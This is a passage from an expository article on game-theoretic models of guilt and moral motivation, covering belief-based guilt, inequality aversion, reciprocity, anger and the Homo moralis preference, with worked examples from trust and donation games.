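# Guilt, responsibility and moral emotions in game-theoretic models of agent behaviour

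## Games, payoffs and three meanings of guilt

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its standard models assume that players want only money or points for themselves, and so predict far less cooperation than people show. People tip taxi drivers they will never meet again, and many pay taxes they could evade. Since the late 1980s economists have tried to explain such behaviour by adding emotions and moral duties to their models, and much of this work concerns guilt. Evolutionary theorists use related models to ask how a tendency to feel guilty could survive when it puts the individual at some disadvantage. Computer scientists have used both lines of work to design artificial agents that have to cooperate.

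These researchers use the word guilt in three ways. Some mean the discomfort of disappointing another person, some the discomfort of having more than another person, and some a penalty that a simulated agent incurs after it cheats. The definition matters because a player who cooperates under one may well defect under another.

### Payoffs, utility and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A game specifies who the players are, what each can do, and what each receives for every combination of actions. A player's payoff is what the player receives, usually money or points. A player's utility is what the player tries to maximise, which may include moral concerns as well as the payoff. Economists often use the two words interchangeably, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) distinguish them in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, and the study of moral motives depends on this distinction.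 For example, a person who gains ten dollars at a friend's expense has a payoff of ten dollars but may have a utility well below that.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between private gain and common benefit, and the donation game is its simplest version. Two players, Ann and Bob, decide at the same time whether to help each other. A player who helps (cooperates) loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. A player who refuses to help (defects) loses nothing. The table shows the payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, with Ann's first.

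| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

An action is a best reply if no other action would give the player more utility, given what the other player does. Suppose Ann cares only about her payoff. If Bob cooperates, she gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Defecting is her best reply either way, and the same holds for Bob.

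A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player gains by switching alone. In the donation game's only Nash equilibrium, both players defect and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Rosenstock and O'Connor, in *When it's Good to Feel Bad*, use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their own Prisoner's Dilemma and point out that only the ordering of the payoffs makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

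### The trust game and beliefs about beliefs

In a trust game, one player can take a risk by trusting the other. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, ran a small version in a laboratory at Bocconi University in Milan. The first player can stop, in which case both get €4, or continue. If the first player continues, the second player can share, which gives both €8, or take, which gives her €11 and the first player nothing. Stringhi had the second players commit to a choice before they knew whether the first had continued. A second player who cares only about money will take. A first player who foresees this will stop, so each gets €4 instead of the €8 they could have had.

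The first player's best choice depends on a first-order belief, a belief about what someone will do. If he thinks the second player will share with probability p, he expects 8p euros from continuing, which is more than the certain €4 when p is above one half. A second-order belief is a belief about what another player expects to happen. To measure both, Stringhi asked each first player to estimate how many of the eight second players would share, asked each second player to guess her partner's estimate, and paid 50 cents for every correct answer.

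In ordinary game theory, that guess doesn't affect the second player's choice between €8 and €11. But if she minds disappointing people, what her partner was hoping for also matters to her. Economists call a game psychological when utility depends in this way on the players' beliefs as well as on their actions.

### Guilt and shame in psychology

Psychologists describe guilt as distress at having harmed someone or let them down, together with an urge to put it right. Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton (1994), in *Guilt*, argued that guilt is as much an interpersonal process as an internal one. They traced it both to transgressions and to "positive inequities", in which the person who feels guilty has gained more from a relationship than the other person.

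Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, distinguish the two emotions by responsibility. Guilt concerns harm for which a person holds herself responsible, while shame concerns her failure to be what she would like to be, which may be nobody's fault. The usual distinction is that a guilty person thinks "I did a bad thing" and an ashamed person thinks "I am a bad person", so guilt leads to apology and repair, and shame to hiding. Miceli and Castelfranchi object that a man can feel guilty for being a coward, which is a judgement on himself, and that guilty people quite often play down the harm or disparage the victim instead of apologising. The responsibility criterion suits game theory rather well, since a player has chosen an action and usually knows how it affects the other player.

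There is some evidence that guilt influences people even when nobody is watching. In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025) had 7,978 people choose between a selfish and a generous division of money with a stranger. Fewer people chose the generous division when they could avoid finding out how their choice would affect the stranger. Full information made the most difference to people who scored high on guilt relative to shame. Publishing the choices online made almost no difference, but this was a weak test of shame because the audience were anonymous strangers. In a summary of the study, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho (2025) concedes that people who can act on one's reputation later might have a much stronger effect.

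### How modellers define guilt

Belief-based guilt is a loss of utility from giving someone less than they expected to get. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, worked out the general theory, and its simplest form is

utility = own payoff − θ × (what the other player expected − what the other player got),

where the bracket counts as zero if the other player got at least what he expected. The weight θ is the player's guilt sensitivity. It is a kind of price: the number of euros she would give up to spare the other player one euro of disappointment. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's later survey, a taxi passenger with θ above 1 tips exactly what she believes the driver expects, whatever that is. She cannot see his expectation, so she has to go by her second-order belief. Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel (2010), in *Measuring the willingness to pay to avoid guilt*,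 put numbers on the price with a large representative sample of the Dutch population. They estimated that people would pay between 0.40 and 0.80 euro to avoid letting another player down by one euro.

Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2019), in *Guilt aversion in economics and psychology*, found that θ correlates well with the TOSCA-3, a standard psychological questionnaire on guilt and shame. But research that Miceli and Castelfranchi review suggests that the TOSCA's guilt scale measures readiness to make amends and has little or no relation to feelings of guilt. The correlation is therefore better evidence that θ measures a disposition to make amends than that it measures how bad people feel.

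Guilt as inequality aversion needs no beliefs at all. It comes from the utility function of Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, which for two players is

utility = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0),

where x is the player's own payoff and y the other player's. The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt themselves write of "advantageous inequality"; the name guilt for β is a label that other modellers have attached. They assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the other player. One with β = 1 would throw a dollar away just to shrink her lead, which they find very implausible. In larger groups each player compares herself with every other player and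 averages the losses.

Fehr and Schmidt left out beliefs and intentions because psychological games are much harder to apply, and they wanted to analyse markets and groups. As a result, β has nothing to do with wrongdoing. Someone who wins a lottery "feels guilty" in this sense toward someone who lost, though she has harmed nobody.

The models that treat guilt as a penalty after defection are mainly evolutionary. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), simulated agents play the donation game over many rounds, and a guilt-prone agent that defects then loses γ from its payoff. This penalty represents the self-punishment by which the agent relieves its guilt. Its size does not depend on how much the partner expected or how far ahead the defector ended up. Some economists also use a fixed penalty. *A Representation Theorem for Guilt Aversion* (Jensen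 and Kozlovskaya, 2016) describes a model by López-Pérez in which guilt is all or nothing, depending only on whether the player breached the social norm.

### One choice under each definition

Suppose Bob cooperates in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Ann gets 3 if she defects and 2 if she cooperates. Guilt makes cooperation her better reply if it reduces the value of defecting by more than 1.

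Ann's defection leaves her with 3 and Bob with −1. Under inequality aversion, being 4 ahead reduces her utility to 3 − 4β, which is less than 2 when β exceeds 1/4. The general threshold is c/(b + c).

Belief-based guilt requires one more quantity, the probability q that Bob puts on being helped. He has paid 1 to help Ann, so he expects 3q − 1. If she defects he gets −1, and the let-down is 3q. Ann's utility from defecting is then 3 − 3qθ, which is less than 2 when θ exceeds 1/(3q), or c/(qb) in general. (Since Ann cannot observe q, she uses her best guess at it.)

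A flat cost is the easy case. Defecting gives 3 − γ, so the cost must exceed 1, which is simply c.

| Meaning of guilt | Ann's utility if she cooperates | Ann's utility if she defects | Cooperation is the better reply when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt as inequality aversion | 2 | 3 − 4β | β > 1/4 |
| Belief-based guilt | 2 | 3 − 3qθ | θ > 1/(3q) |
| Flat cost of defecting | 2 | 3 − γ | γ > 1 |

Bob's expectations affect Ann's choice only under belief-based guilt. If he is certain of help, she helps when θ exceeds 1/3. If he thinks help is as likely as not, θ must exceed 2/3, and if he gives it one chance in ten, θ must exceed 3.3. At the top of the Dutch estimates, θ = 0.8, Ann helps if Bob puts the chance of help above about 42 percent. At the bottom, θ = 0.4, he has to put it above 83 percent. This is an uncomfortable feature in a model of conscience, because if Bob has learned to expect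 no help, Ann gives him none and feels no guilt.

The definitions also give different results if Bob defects. Mutual defection leaves both players at 0, so inequality aversion gives Ann no reason to help, because she would only fall behind. The thresholds for θ and γ do not change. Taken literally, this means Ann feels just as guilty about disappointing Bob while he is cheating her, which is hard to believe of most people. Evolutionary modellers found a similar problem, since defectors exploit agents that feel guilty whatever their partner does. They therefore introduced social guilt, which an agent feels only if its partner also feels guilty for defecting.

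Stringhi tested belief-based guilt against inequality aversion in the trust game. One treatment doubled the first player's amounts, to €8 for stopping and €16 if the second player shares, and left the second player's unchanged. Taking then disappoints a partner who expected sharing by twice as much, so belief-based guilt should produce at least as much sharing as before. But sharing also leaves the second player €8 behind, so inequality aversion predicts less of it. The rate of sharing fell from 44.1 percent to 20.3 percent. With 128 participants, that is decent evidence against belief-based guilt as the main motive in this game. It is weaker evidence for guilt in the sense of β, because the treatments differed in how far behind sharing left the second player, and α measures the aversion to being behind.

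A flat cost above the threshold of 1 changes Ann's mind only if she foresees it and weighs it before she acts, as López-Pérez's players do. The agents of Cimpeanu and colleagues make no such calculation. Each has a fixed strategy, and one of the available strategies is to defect in every round and lose γ each time, however large γ is. The cost lowers the agent's payoff, which represents reproductive success and determines how readily other agents copy the strategy. If γ = 1.5 and the partner cooperates, a guilty defector nets 1.5 in a single round, less than the 2 a cooperator gets, but a defector incapable of guilt still gets 3. Raising γ further lowers only the guilty defector's payoff.

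## Guilt as falling short of what others expect

Of the three meanings of guilt, only the belief-based one required economists to change their definition of a game. The other two depend only on what the players did and what each received, which ordinary game theory has always been able to represent.

### Why outcomes are not enough

In an ordinary game, each player's utility depends only on how play ends, not on what anyone expected. If a taxi passenger tips $3, the outcome is the same whether the driver expected $1 or $5, so her best tip can't depend on his expectations.

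Fixed payoffs for each outcome cannot capture some preferences that depend on what others expect. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), who founded psychological game theory, gave an example that Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote in their survey of the field. A woman can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. If he expects flowers, she would rather send chocolates, and if he expects chocolates, she would rather send flowers. In equilibrium his expectations match her plan, so she cannot always send the same gift. The only equilibrium is for her to send each with probability one half. By contrast, an ordinary game with a finite number of choices and a single active player always has an equilibrium in which that player makes one choice with certainty, because a choice with the highest payoff stays best whatever others expect.

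Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti therefore let a player's utility depend on how the game ends and on her beliefs about what others will do, about what they believe, and so on without limit. Economists already had a theory of games with incomplete information, in which players also hold beliefs about beliefs, but those beliefs concern facts such as an opponent's skill or tastes, and the modeller assumes them. In a psychological game the beliefs concern what the players will do, so the theory has to explain the beliefs together with the behaviour.

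Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, found this framework too narrow in four ways. It considered only the beliefs players hold before play begins, although people learn about a partner's expectations from what he does. It considered only a player's own beliefs, although an unemployed woman may care what her neighbour, whose taxes pay for her benefits, concludes about her efforts to find work. It also left out plans. Suppose the first player in a trust game could throw away his share at the end, and had planned to all along. He never expected any money, so a second player who takes everything does not let him down, even though this looks like an ordinary betrayal. Finally, it covered only equilibria, in which everyone's beliefs are correct, although there is often no good reason to expect strangers to reach one.

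In the 2009 framework, a player's utility can depend on the other players' plans and on everyone's beliefs as they change during the game. This makes guilt simpler to write down, because the second player's utility can depend directly on what the first player actually expects. She cannot see that expectation, so she uses her second-order belief to work out which choice is best.

### From an expectation to a feeling of guilt

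Battigalli and Dufwenberg build their 2007 theory of guilt in four steps. They start with the expected payoff. Before play, player j has a plan and some beliefs about what the others will do, and together these imply an average payoff, E. The second step is the let-down, which is the amount by which j's actual payoff falls short of E:

D = max(0, E − j's payoff).

The third step isolates the part of the let-down that player i caused. Holding fixed what everyone else did, find the smallest let-down that i could have brought about by acting differently, and subtract it:

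G = D − (the smallest D that i could have achieved).

Say a woman expects to end the day with $100, including $20 that a friend owes her. A burglar takes the other $80 and the friend doesn't pay. Her let-down is $100. It would have been $80 if the friend had paid, so the friend's part is $20. The last step puts this quantity into the utility function for what Battigalli and Dufwenberg call simple guilt:

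utility of i = i's own payoff − θ × G.

With several other players, i adds up one such term for each, and may be more sensitive toward some than others. Since i doesn't know what the others expected, i maximises the average value of this utility given i's own beliefs. Replacing G with D recovers the simplest formula for belief-based guilt and leads to the same choices, because i's actions do not affect the amount subtracted in the third step. Battigalli and Dufwenberg keep G because a player cannot be guilty of what others did.

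The model is easiest to apply to the taxi passenger, since the driver makes no choice and her tip is his whole payoff. If she has $20 and the driver expects $5, each dollar she tips up to $5 costs her $1 and spares her θ dollars' worth of guilt. Tipping more than $5 doesn't reduce her guilt any further.

| Tip | Her utility if θ = 2 | Her utility if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 17.5 |
| $3 | 13 | 16 |
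| $5 | 15 | 15 |
| $6 | 14 | 14 |

The best tip is $5 for any θ above 1 and nothing for any θ below 1. If the passenger is unsure what the driver expects, an extra dollar reduces her guilt only if he expects more than she already plans to give. She therefore keeps adding dollars as long as θ times the probability that he expects more is greater than 1. A passenger with θ = 2 stops where the driver is as likely to expect more as to expect less. One with θ = 1.25 stops as soon as the probability that he expects more drops below 80 percent, so her tip is fairly low.

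In this theory, a player can avoid guilt by acting on the prospect of it, so the passenger who tips $5 never feels guilty. Battigalli and Dufwenberg remark that this approach comes naturally to economists, whereas psychologists mostly study guilt that people actually feel. The model also leaves out what happens after the damage is done, including apology and repair, and the survey acknowledges that this may be a real restriction.

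### Trust, promises and what a player can infer

In the trust game Battigalli and Dufwenberg analyse in the survey, both players get 5 if the first player (he) does not trust the second (she). If he trusts her, she can share, which gives each of them 10, or grab, which gives her 14 and him nothing. Let E be the payoff he expected before the game, and suppose that only she is prone to guilt.

| What happens | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Second player's utility |
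|---|---|---|---|
| He trusts, she shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| He trusts, she grabs | 0 | 14 | 14 − θE |

She prefers to share if 14 − θE is less than 10, that is, if θE exceeds 4. However sensitive she is, she will grab if she thinks he expected little enough.

But she can infer something about E from his decision to trust her. He could have had 5 for certain, so if he cares about his own payoff and thinks clearly, he trusts her only if he expects at least 5. Grabbing is therefore worth at most 14 − 5θ to her, which is less than 10 whenever θ exceeds 4/5. If he can follow her reasoning, he knows that she will share, and he trusts her. He now expects 10 instead of 5, which gives her still more reason to share. Dufwenberg named this reasoning psychological forward induction. It is attractive because it doesn't assume from the start that the players' beliefs match, but it does assume that the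 first player is out for himself. A generous man might trust her while expecting nothing, and if she suspects this, the inference fails.

When θ is below 4/5, his trust alone no longer determines her choice. With θ = 0.6, for example, if she thinks he expects 10, grabbing is worth 14 − 6 = 8 to her, so she shares. If she thinks he expects only 5, grabbing is worth 14 − 3 = 11, so she grabs. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If he expects her to share, he trusts her, and she shares because she thinks he expects it. If he expects her to grab, he keeps his money, and she would grab if he trusted her.

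A promise can move the players from the bad pattern to the good one. If she says "I will share", he believes her, and she believes that he does, then E is 10 and keeping her word is her best reply. In this game a promise can work for any θ above 2/5, and it is needed only when θ is below 4/5. The Dutch estimates of Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel cover exactly this range, although the match with these payoffs is a coincidence. As Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out, the theory allows promises to help but does not guarantee that they will. If he takes her words for cheap talk, they give her no extra reason to share.

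All of this assumes that he knows her θ, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg themselves called "clearly farfetched" in 2007. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2015) argue in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game* that the assumption cannot hold in a laboratory, where the players are strangers. In their version of the game, both players get 1 if he does not trust her. If he does, both get 2 if she shares, while she gets 4 and he gets nothing if she grabs. She shares if θ times the probability he assigned to her sharing exceeds 1. In one of their examples, θ is either below 1 or above 2. If it is below 1, she never shares, because the product cannot exceed 1, and if it is above 2, she always shares once trusted, because he trusts her only if he thinks the probability that she will share is at least 1/2.

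He trusts her if he thinks high types are at least as common as low types. But the more low types there are, the less he expects to receive if he knows about them, and the less guilt a person with a moderate θ feels about not sharing with him. If he is sure she will share, he expects 2, and she shares if her θ is above 1. If he thinks only 60 percent of people share, he expects 1.2, and her θ must be above 1.67.

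### Guilt from blame

Simple guilt concerns the harm a player does, whether or not the victim finds out who did it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2007 paper also models guilt from blame, in which a player cares what the victim will think of him. When player i chooses his strategy, he expects to let player j down by some amount. At the end of the game, j estimates that amount from what she has observed. Her estimate is the blame, and i's utility is his own payoff minus θ times the blame. Player i therefore has to guess what j will conclude about what i thought j was expecting.

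An example with two would-be thieves shows how the two versions differ. Cleo has $2. Ann and Bob decide simultaneously whether to steal from her. If only one steals, the thief gets the $2. If both steal, they get $1 each. Either way, Cleo is left with nothing and sees only that her money is gone. Suppose everyone expects neither Ann nor Bob to steal, so Cleo expects to keep her $2.

Under simple guilt, Ann gains 2 by stealing and lets Cleo down by 2. Her utility is 2 − 2θ if she steals and 0 if she abstains, so she abstains when θ is above 1. The same is true for Bob, so both abstaining is an equilibrium.

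Under guilt from blame, Ann has to consider whom Cleo would suspect. Cleo expected no theft, and two thefts at once would surprise her far more than one, so she concludes that there was a single thief. The probabilities she assigns to Ann and Bob must therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or less. If Ann's is exactly one half, the blame she can expect is half of 2, and stealing gives her 2 − θ, which is positive for any θ below 2. With θ between 1 and 2, abstaining is therefore an equilibrium under simple guilt but not under guilt from blame. Above 2, it is an equilibrium under guilt from blame only if Cleo's suspicions are spread evenly enough. At θ = 2.5, she must assign Ann and Bob a probability of at least 40 percent each.

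The threshold for θ rises with the number of suspects. With ten possible thieves, at least one faces a suspicion of 10 percent or less, and θ would have to be 10 or more to deter that person. If Cleo had a camera, the threshold would return to 1.

A player can escape blame when bad luck could explain the outcome, just as when someone else could have caused it. In the survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg change the trust game so that sharing gives the first player 12 with probability 5/6 and nothing with probability 1/6. If he ends up with nothing, he never learns whether she grabbed. The more certain he is that she will share, the less he blames her when he gets nothing. If he is completely certain, he puts it down to chance and does not blame her at all, so her best reply is to grab, however large θ is. Under simple guilt she would still share, given a high enough θ, and if he learns afterwards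 what she did, the two versions of guilt give similar results again. Experimenters can therefore tell the two motives apart by varying what the first player finds out.

### Efficient outcomes, and what chance does to them

Even strong guilt does not guarantee cooperation in games where everyone moves at once and chance plays no part. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that in these games, if no player randomises, any equilibrium of the game played for money alone remains one at every level of guilt sensitivity. In the thieves example, if Cleo expects both thieves to rob her, she expects $0, so neither lets her down by robbing her, and each prefers $1 to nothing. Mutual defection in the donation game remains an equilibrium for the same reason.

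Guilt can have a larger effect when the players move in turn. In the trust game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 14, a first player who plans not to trust expects 5. If he trusted the second player and she grabbed, he would get 5 less than he expected. If her guilt sensitivity θ exceeds 4/5, she would rather share, so he has no reason not to trust her.

Their most encouraging result is that guilt can sustain efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if every other outcome gives at least one player less. For any efficient outcome in a game without chance, there is an equilibrium that leads to it with certainty, provided all players are sensitive enough to simple guilt. If everyone expects the efficient outcome, any departure from it gives somebody less than they expected. The sensitivity needed depends on the ratio of what a player could gain from a departure to what the short-changed player would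 lose. If every player's θ is above the largest such ratio in the game, nobody wants to depart. For sharing in the trust game, the second player could gain 4 by taking 10 from the first, so the ratio is 2/5, which is also the threshold at which a promise begins to work. In the donation game, the ratio is 1/3, the θ that Ann needs when Bob is certain of help.

This equilibrium result requires the players to be right about each other's expectations. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, object that standard equilibrium concepts assume such correct beliefs "without serious justification". They prefer to ask what players could work out by reasoning about each other or learn from repeated play. The reasoning in the trust game with θ above 4/5 meets this stricter standard, since each step follows from the one before. In the donation game,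 by contrast, the theory gives Ann and Bob no reason to expect help.

The result no longer holds once chance enters. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's counterexample, Ann chooses between two actions that affect Bob's payoff, and she gets nothing either way. The safe action gives Bob $5. The risky one gives him $12 or nothing with equal probability, which is $6 on average. One would expect an agent who cares about Bob to choose the gamble.

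Suppose she gambles, and Bob knows it and expects 6. Half the time he gets nothing and falls 6 short, so the average let-down is 3. If she switched to the safe action, he would get 5 and be only 1 short, so even the slightest guilt makes her switch. If Bob instead expects 5, the safe action doesn't let him down, while the gamble would leave him 2.5 short on average. She therefore plays safe whichever he expects, and her guilt leaves Bob a dollar worse off on average.

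The agent feels guilty when Bob gets less than he expects, but gets no offsetting benefit when he gets more. If the gamble pays a prize or nothing with equal chances, choosing it is an equilibrium only if the prize is at least $20. The gamble must therefore pay at least $10 on average, twice the safe payment, even if Bob is risk-neutral. An agent of this kind aims to avoid disappointing Bob, which is different from aiming to serve his interests.

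### Reciprocity and anger

Belief-based guilt is one of several motives that psychological games can represent. The first that economists worked out in detail was reciprocity, the wish to be kind to those who are kind and unkind to those who are not. Rabin (1993) modelled it for simultaneous games, and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended it to games played in turns. Battigalli and Dufwenberg sketch the later version. A player's kindness is the payoff she believes she is giving the other player, minus the midpoint between the least and the most that she believes she could have given him. Her utility is then

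own payoff + θ × (her kindness to him) × (his kindness to her),

where θ now measures her sensitivity to reciprocity. The product is positive when both are kind or both are unkind, so she gains by responding in the same spirit.

Guilt and reciprocity both lead the second player to share in the trust game, but the more the first player expects her to share, the stronger the motive from guilt and the weaker the motive from reciprocity. Let q be the probability that he gives to her sharing. If he trusts her, he expects her to receive 14 − 4q, whereas she would have received 5 if he had not, so his kindness is 4.5 − 2q. He is kinder if he trusts her while fearing that she will grab, because he is knowingly giving her 14, than if he is sure that she will share and trusts her as an investment. Her own kindness is 5 if she shares and −5 if she grabs, so sharing is her better reply when θ exceeds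 4/(45 − 20q).

| Probability he gives to sharing | θ needed under simple guilt | θ needed under reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The two columns use different units, so only the direction of change within each column is meaningful. As the first player grows more confident that his partner will share, a guilt-prone partner becomes easier to persuade to share, while a reciprocal partner becomes harder to persuade. If raising the first player's expectations increases sharing, that is evidence for guilt over reciprocity.

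Reciprocity also depends on how a player came to have the choice. Battigalli and colleagues compare two games. In one, Bob decides whether to keep $4 or split it with Ann, who can do nothing. In the other, Ann must first give up a guaranteed $1 to let him decide. If Bob is sure that she meant to take the risk, simple guilt implies that in both games he shares only if θ times the probability Ann assigned to his sharing is at least 1. Under reciprocity, a passive Ann has been neither kind nor unkind to Bob, so he keeps the $4. Most people would probably feel they owe more to someone who took a risk on them than to a bystander with equally high hopes, and simple guilt does not capture this difference.

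But judging a player's offer by the options he had also causes problems. If a player who makes a stingy offer could instead have set off a bomb that reduces both sides' payoffs by 100, his offer counts as generous because he could have done much worse. Reciprocity theorists had to rule out comparisons with choices that hurt everyone, and they still disagree about the details.

The player who is let down may respond with anger. In the model of Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), a player is frustrated when the best she can still hope for is less than she originally expected, and frustration makes her willing to pay to hurt whoever she blames. The model therefore needs a rule for whom she blames. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Abe can pay 1 to make sure that Penny gets 5. If he declines, Ben has to guess the result of a coin toss, and if he guesses wrong, Penny gets only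 1. Don does nothing. Penny can then spend her remaining 1 on taking 2 from Abe, 3 from Ben or 4 from Don.

If she is angry enough, her target depends on the rule by which she assigns blame:

- Under simple anger she blames everyone, and goes after Don, because hurting him is the best value for money.
- If she blames behaviour, she considers who could have prevented her loss by acting differently. That clears Don, and she goes after Ben, who guessed wrong.
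- If she blames intentions, Ben is innocent too, because he had no way of knowing how the coin had landed. That leaves Abe, who exposed her to the risk in order to save 1.

Which rule people follow is an open question, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest it may depend on how tired or drunk they are. The second rule resembles the idea behind formal measures of blameworthiness, which also start from what an agent could have done to prevent a bad outcome. It also resembles the third step in the definition of simple guilt. Guilt from blame, like the third rule, depends on what the culprit meant to do.

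### Expecting too much

In the 2007 model, a player can feel guilty about disappointing even an unreasonable expectation. If the driver expects everything in the passenger's wallet, a passenger with θ above 1 hands it over. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge that a real passenger might find such a driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. They left out the reasonableness of expectations to keep the model simple. Later researchers have begun to study the limits of guilt.

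The omission also affects the result about efficient outcomes, because that result covers even very lopsided ones. In the trust game, the ending in which she gets 14 and he gets nothing is efficient by their definition, since any other ending gives her less. Suppose both players are prone to guilt and both expect this ending. If he kept his money out of the game, he would gain 5, but she would get 9 less than she expected. With a θ above 5/9, he would feel too guilty to do so. She can then take everything without guilt, because he expected nothing, so this plainly exploitative outcome is an equilibrium.

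If expectations create obligations, people also have reason to manipulate them. A person who depends on someone guilt-prone can gain by announcing high expectations. The guilt-prone person can gain by withholding information, as in an example from Nielsen and Sebald (2017) that Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote. Ann has an exam the morning after Bob's birthday party, but she could take it two weeks later instead. If Bob knows about the later date, she feels guilty for missing the party. If he doesn't, he thinks she has a good excuse and does not expect her, so she can stay away without guilt. She therefore has a motive not to mention the later date. Hiding it removes her guilt in the model, although most people would say it makes her conduct worse.

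One remedy is to replace what others expect a player to do with what they think she ought to do. D'Adda, Dufwenberg, Passarelli and Tabellini (2020) do this in a model of dividing money, where the decision-maker wants to do what others consider right, especially when they agree about it. A passenger who thinks the greedy driver knows he is asking too much would then feel no guilt about disappointing him. However, views about what is right are not predictions of behaviour, and psychological games as Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe them do not include such views.

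## Morality as asking what would happen if everyone did the same

In models of belief-based guilt, a player's conduct depends on what others expect of her, even if they expect too little or far too much. Other economists model a player who asks what would happen if everyone did the same. She doesn't need to know what her partner expects, and these models contain no guilt in any of the three senses.

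### A payoff and a thought experiment

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, put the question into a utility function. Let π(x, y) be the payoff to a player who uses strategy x against a partner who uses strategy y. An agent they call Homo moralis has

utility = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The term π(x, y) is her actual payoff, and π(x, x) is the payoff she would get if her partner used the same strategy. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. She is selfish at κ = 0, while at κ = 1 she ignores her partner's actual strategy and picks the one that would serve her best if both used it. Alger and Weibull call the κ = 1 type Homo kantiensis, after Kant's rule to act only on a maxim one could will to be a universal law. The formula is explicit enough to train a language model on, as Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with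 Rational and Moral Preferences*.

In the donation game, Ann's utility works out as follows.

| | Ann's actual payoff | Her payoff if both did the same | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob cooperates, Ann cooperates | b − c | b − c | b − c |
| Bob cooperates, Ann defects | b | 0 | (1 − κ)b |
| Bob defects, Ann cooperates | −c | b − c | κb − c |
| Bob defects, Ann defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann does better by cooperating when κb exceeds c, whatever Bob does. With b = 3 and c = 1, she cooperates if κ is above 1/3. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) estimated an average κ of 0.13 in the laboratory. At that value, the benefit would have to be nearly eight times the cost for her to cooperate.

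The threshold is this sharp because helping lowers an agent's payoff by c whatever the partner does. Other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma have a middle range. In Alger and Weibull's example, the payoffs are 7 for cheating a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for being cheated. Agents with κ below 1/4 defect, those with κ above 2/3 cooperate, and those in between randomise. An agent with κ = 1/2 cooperates with probability 2/3.

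### Why evolution might favour it

Alger and Weibull arrived at this formula by asking which preferences would survive in a large population whose members meet in pairs. Each member maximises her own utility, which may be selfish, altruistic, averse to inequality or almost anything else, but her reproductive success depends only on her payoffs. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Preferences are evolutionarily stable if the people who hold them earn higher payoffs than any small group of mutants with other preferences.

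The result depends on who meets whom. Let σ be the probability that a very rare mutant meets another mutant. It is zero if people meet entirely at random, and positive if like tends to meet like. When the residents play x, a mutant who plays y earns on average

(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y).

This is the utility of Homo moralis, with σ in place of κ. Residents with κ = σ therefore choose the action that would give a rare mutant the highest payoff, and a mutant who acts differently earns less. In a population of defectors, for example, the defectors earn 0, while a rare helper earns σb − c on average. Helpers can spread when σb exceeds c, which is known in biology as Hamilton's rule and is also the condition under which an agent with κ = σ helps.

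Siblings are the simplest case. Suppose each child takes its moral values from one parent, chosen at random. If the values are rare, a child who has them almost certainly has only one parent who does, so a sibling has them with probability 1/2. The stable κ between siblings is then 1/2. Alger and Weibull also consider business students who form two-person partnerships. If a new ethics course changes the values of 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, σ is about 0.2.

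The theory implies that one person can have several degrees of morality, perhaps a high one in the family and almost none in an anonymous market. If people can recognise who belongs to their own group, the stable degree of morality κ toward outsiders in Alger and Weibull's simple model is zero. This fits poorly with the theory's Kantian name, since Kant's rule was meant to cover everyone. The stable κ doesn't depend on the payoffs, so a fine or a reward may change what people do, but it will not cause selection to change how moral they are.

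All this rests on several assumptions:

- The players interact in pairs, and each is equally likely to be in either role.
- They cannot choose their partners, leave them or signal what they are like.
- They play an equilibrium, with correct beliefs about how common each type is.
- Preferences stay private. If others could see them, a different type might do better, because a visible commitment changes how people respond.

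The theorem also doesn't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour, since it excludes mutants who act just as the residents do. In the donation game, a person who always helps out of habit would earn as much as one who helps because she has asked what would happen if everyone refused. The result is a good reason to think evolution can support such conduct, but much weaker evidence that people reason this way.

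Alger and Weibull later extended the theory to larger groups, and Alger and Laslier (2022) applied it to voting.

### Moral consumers

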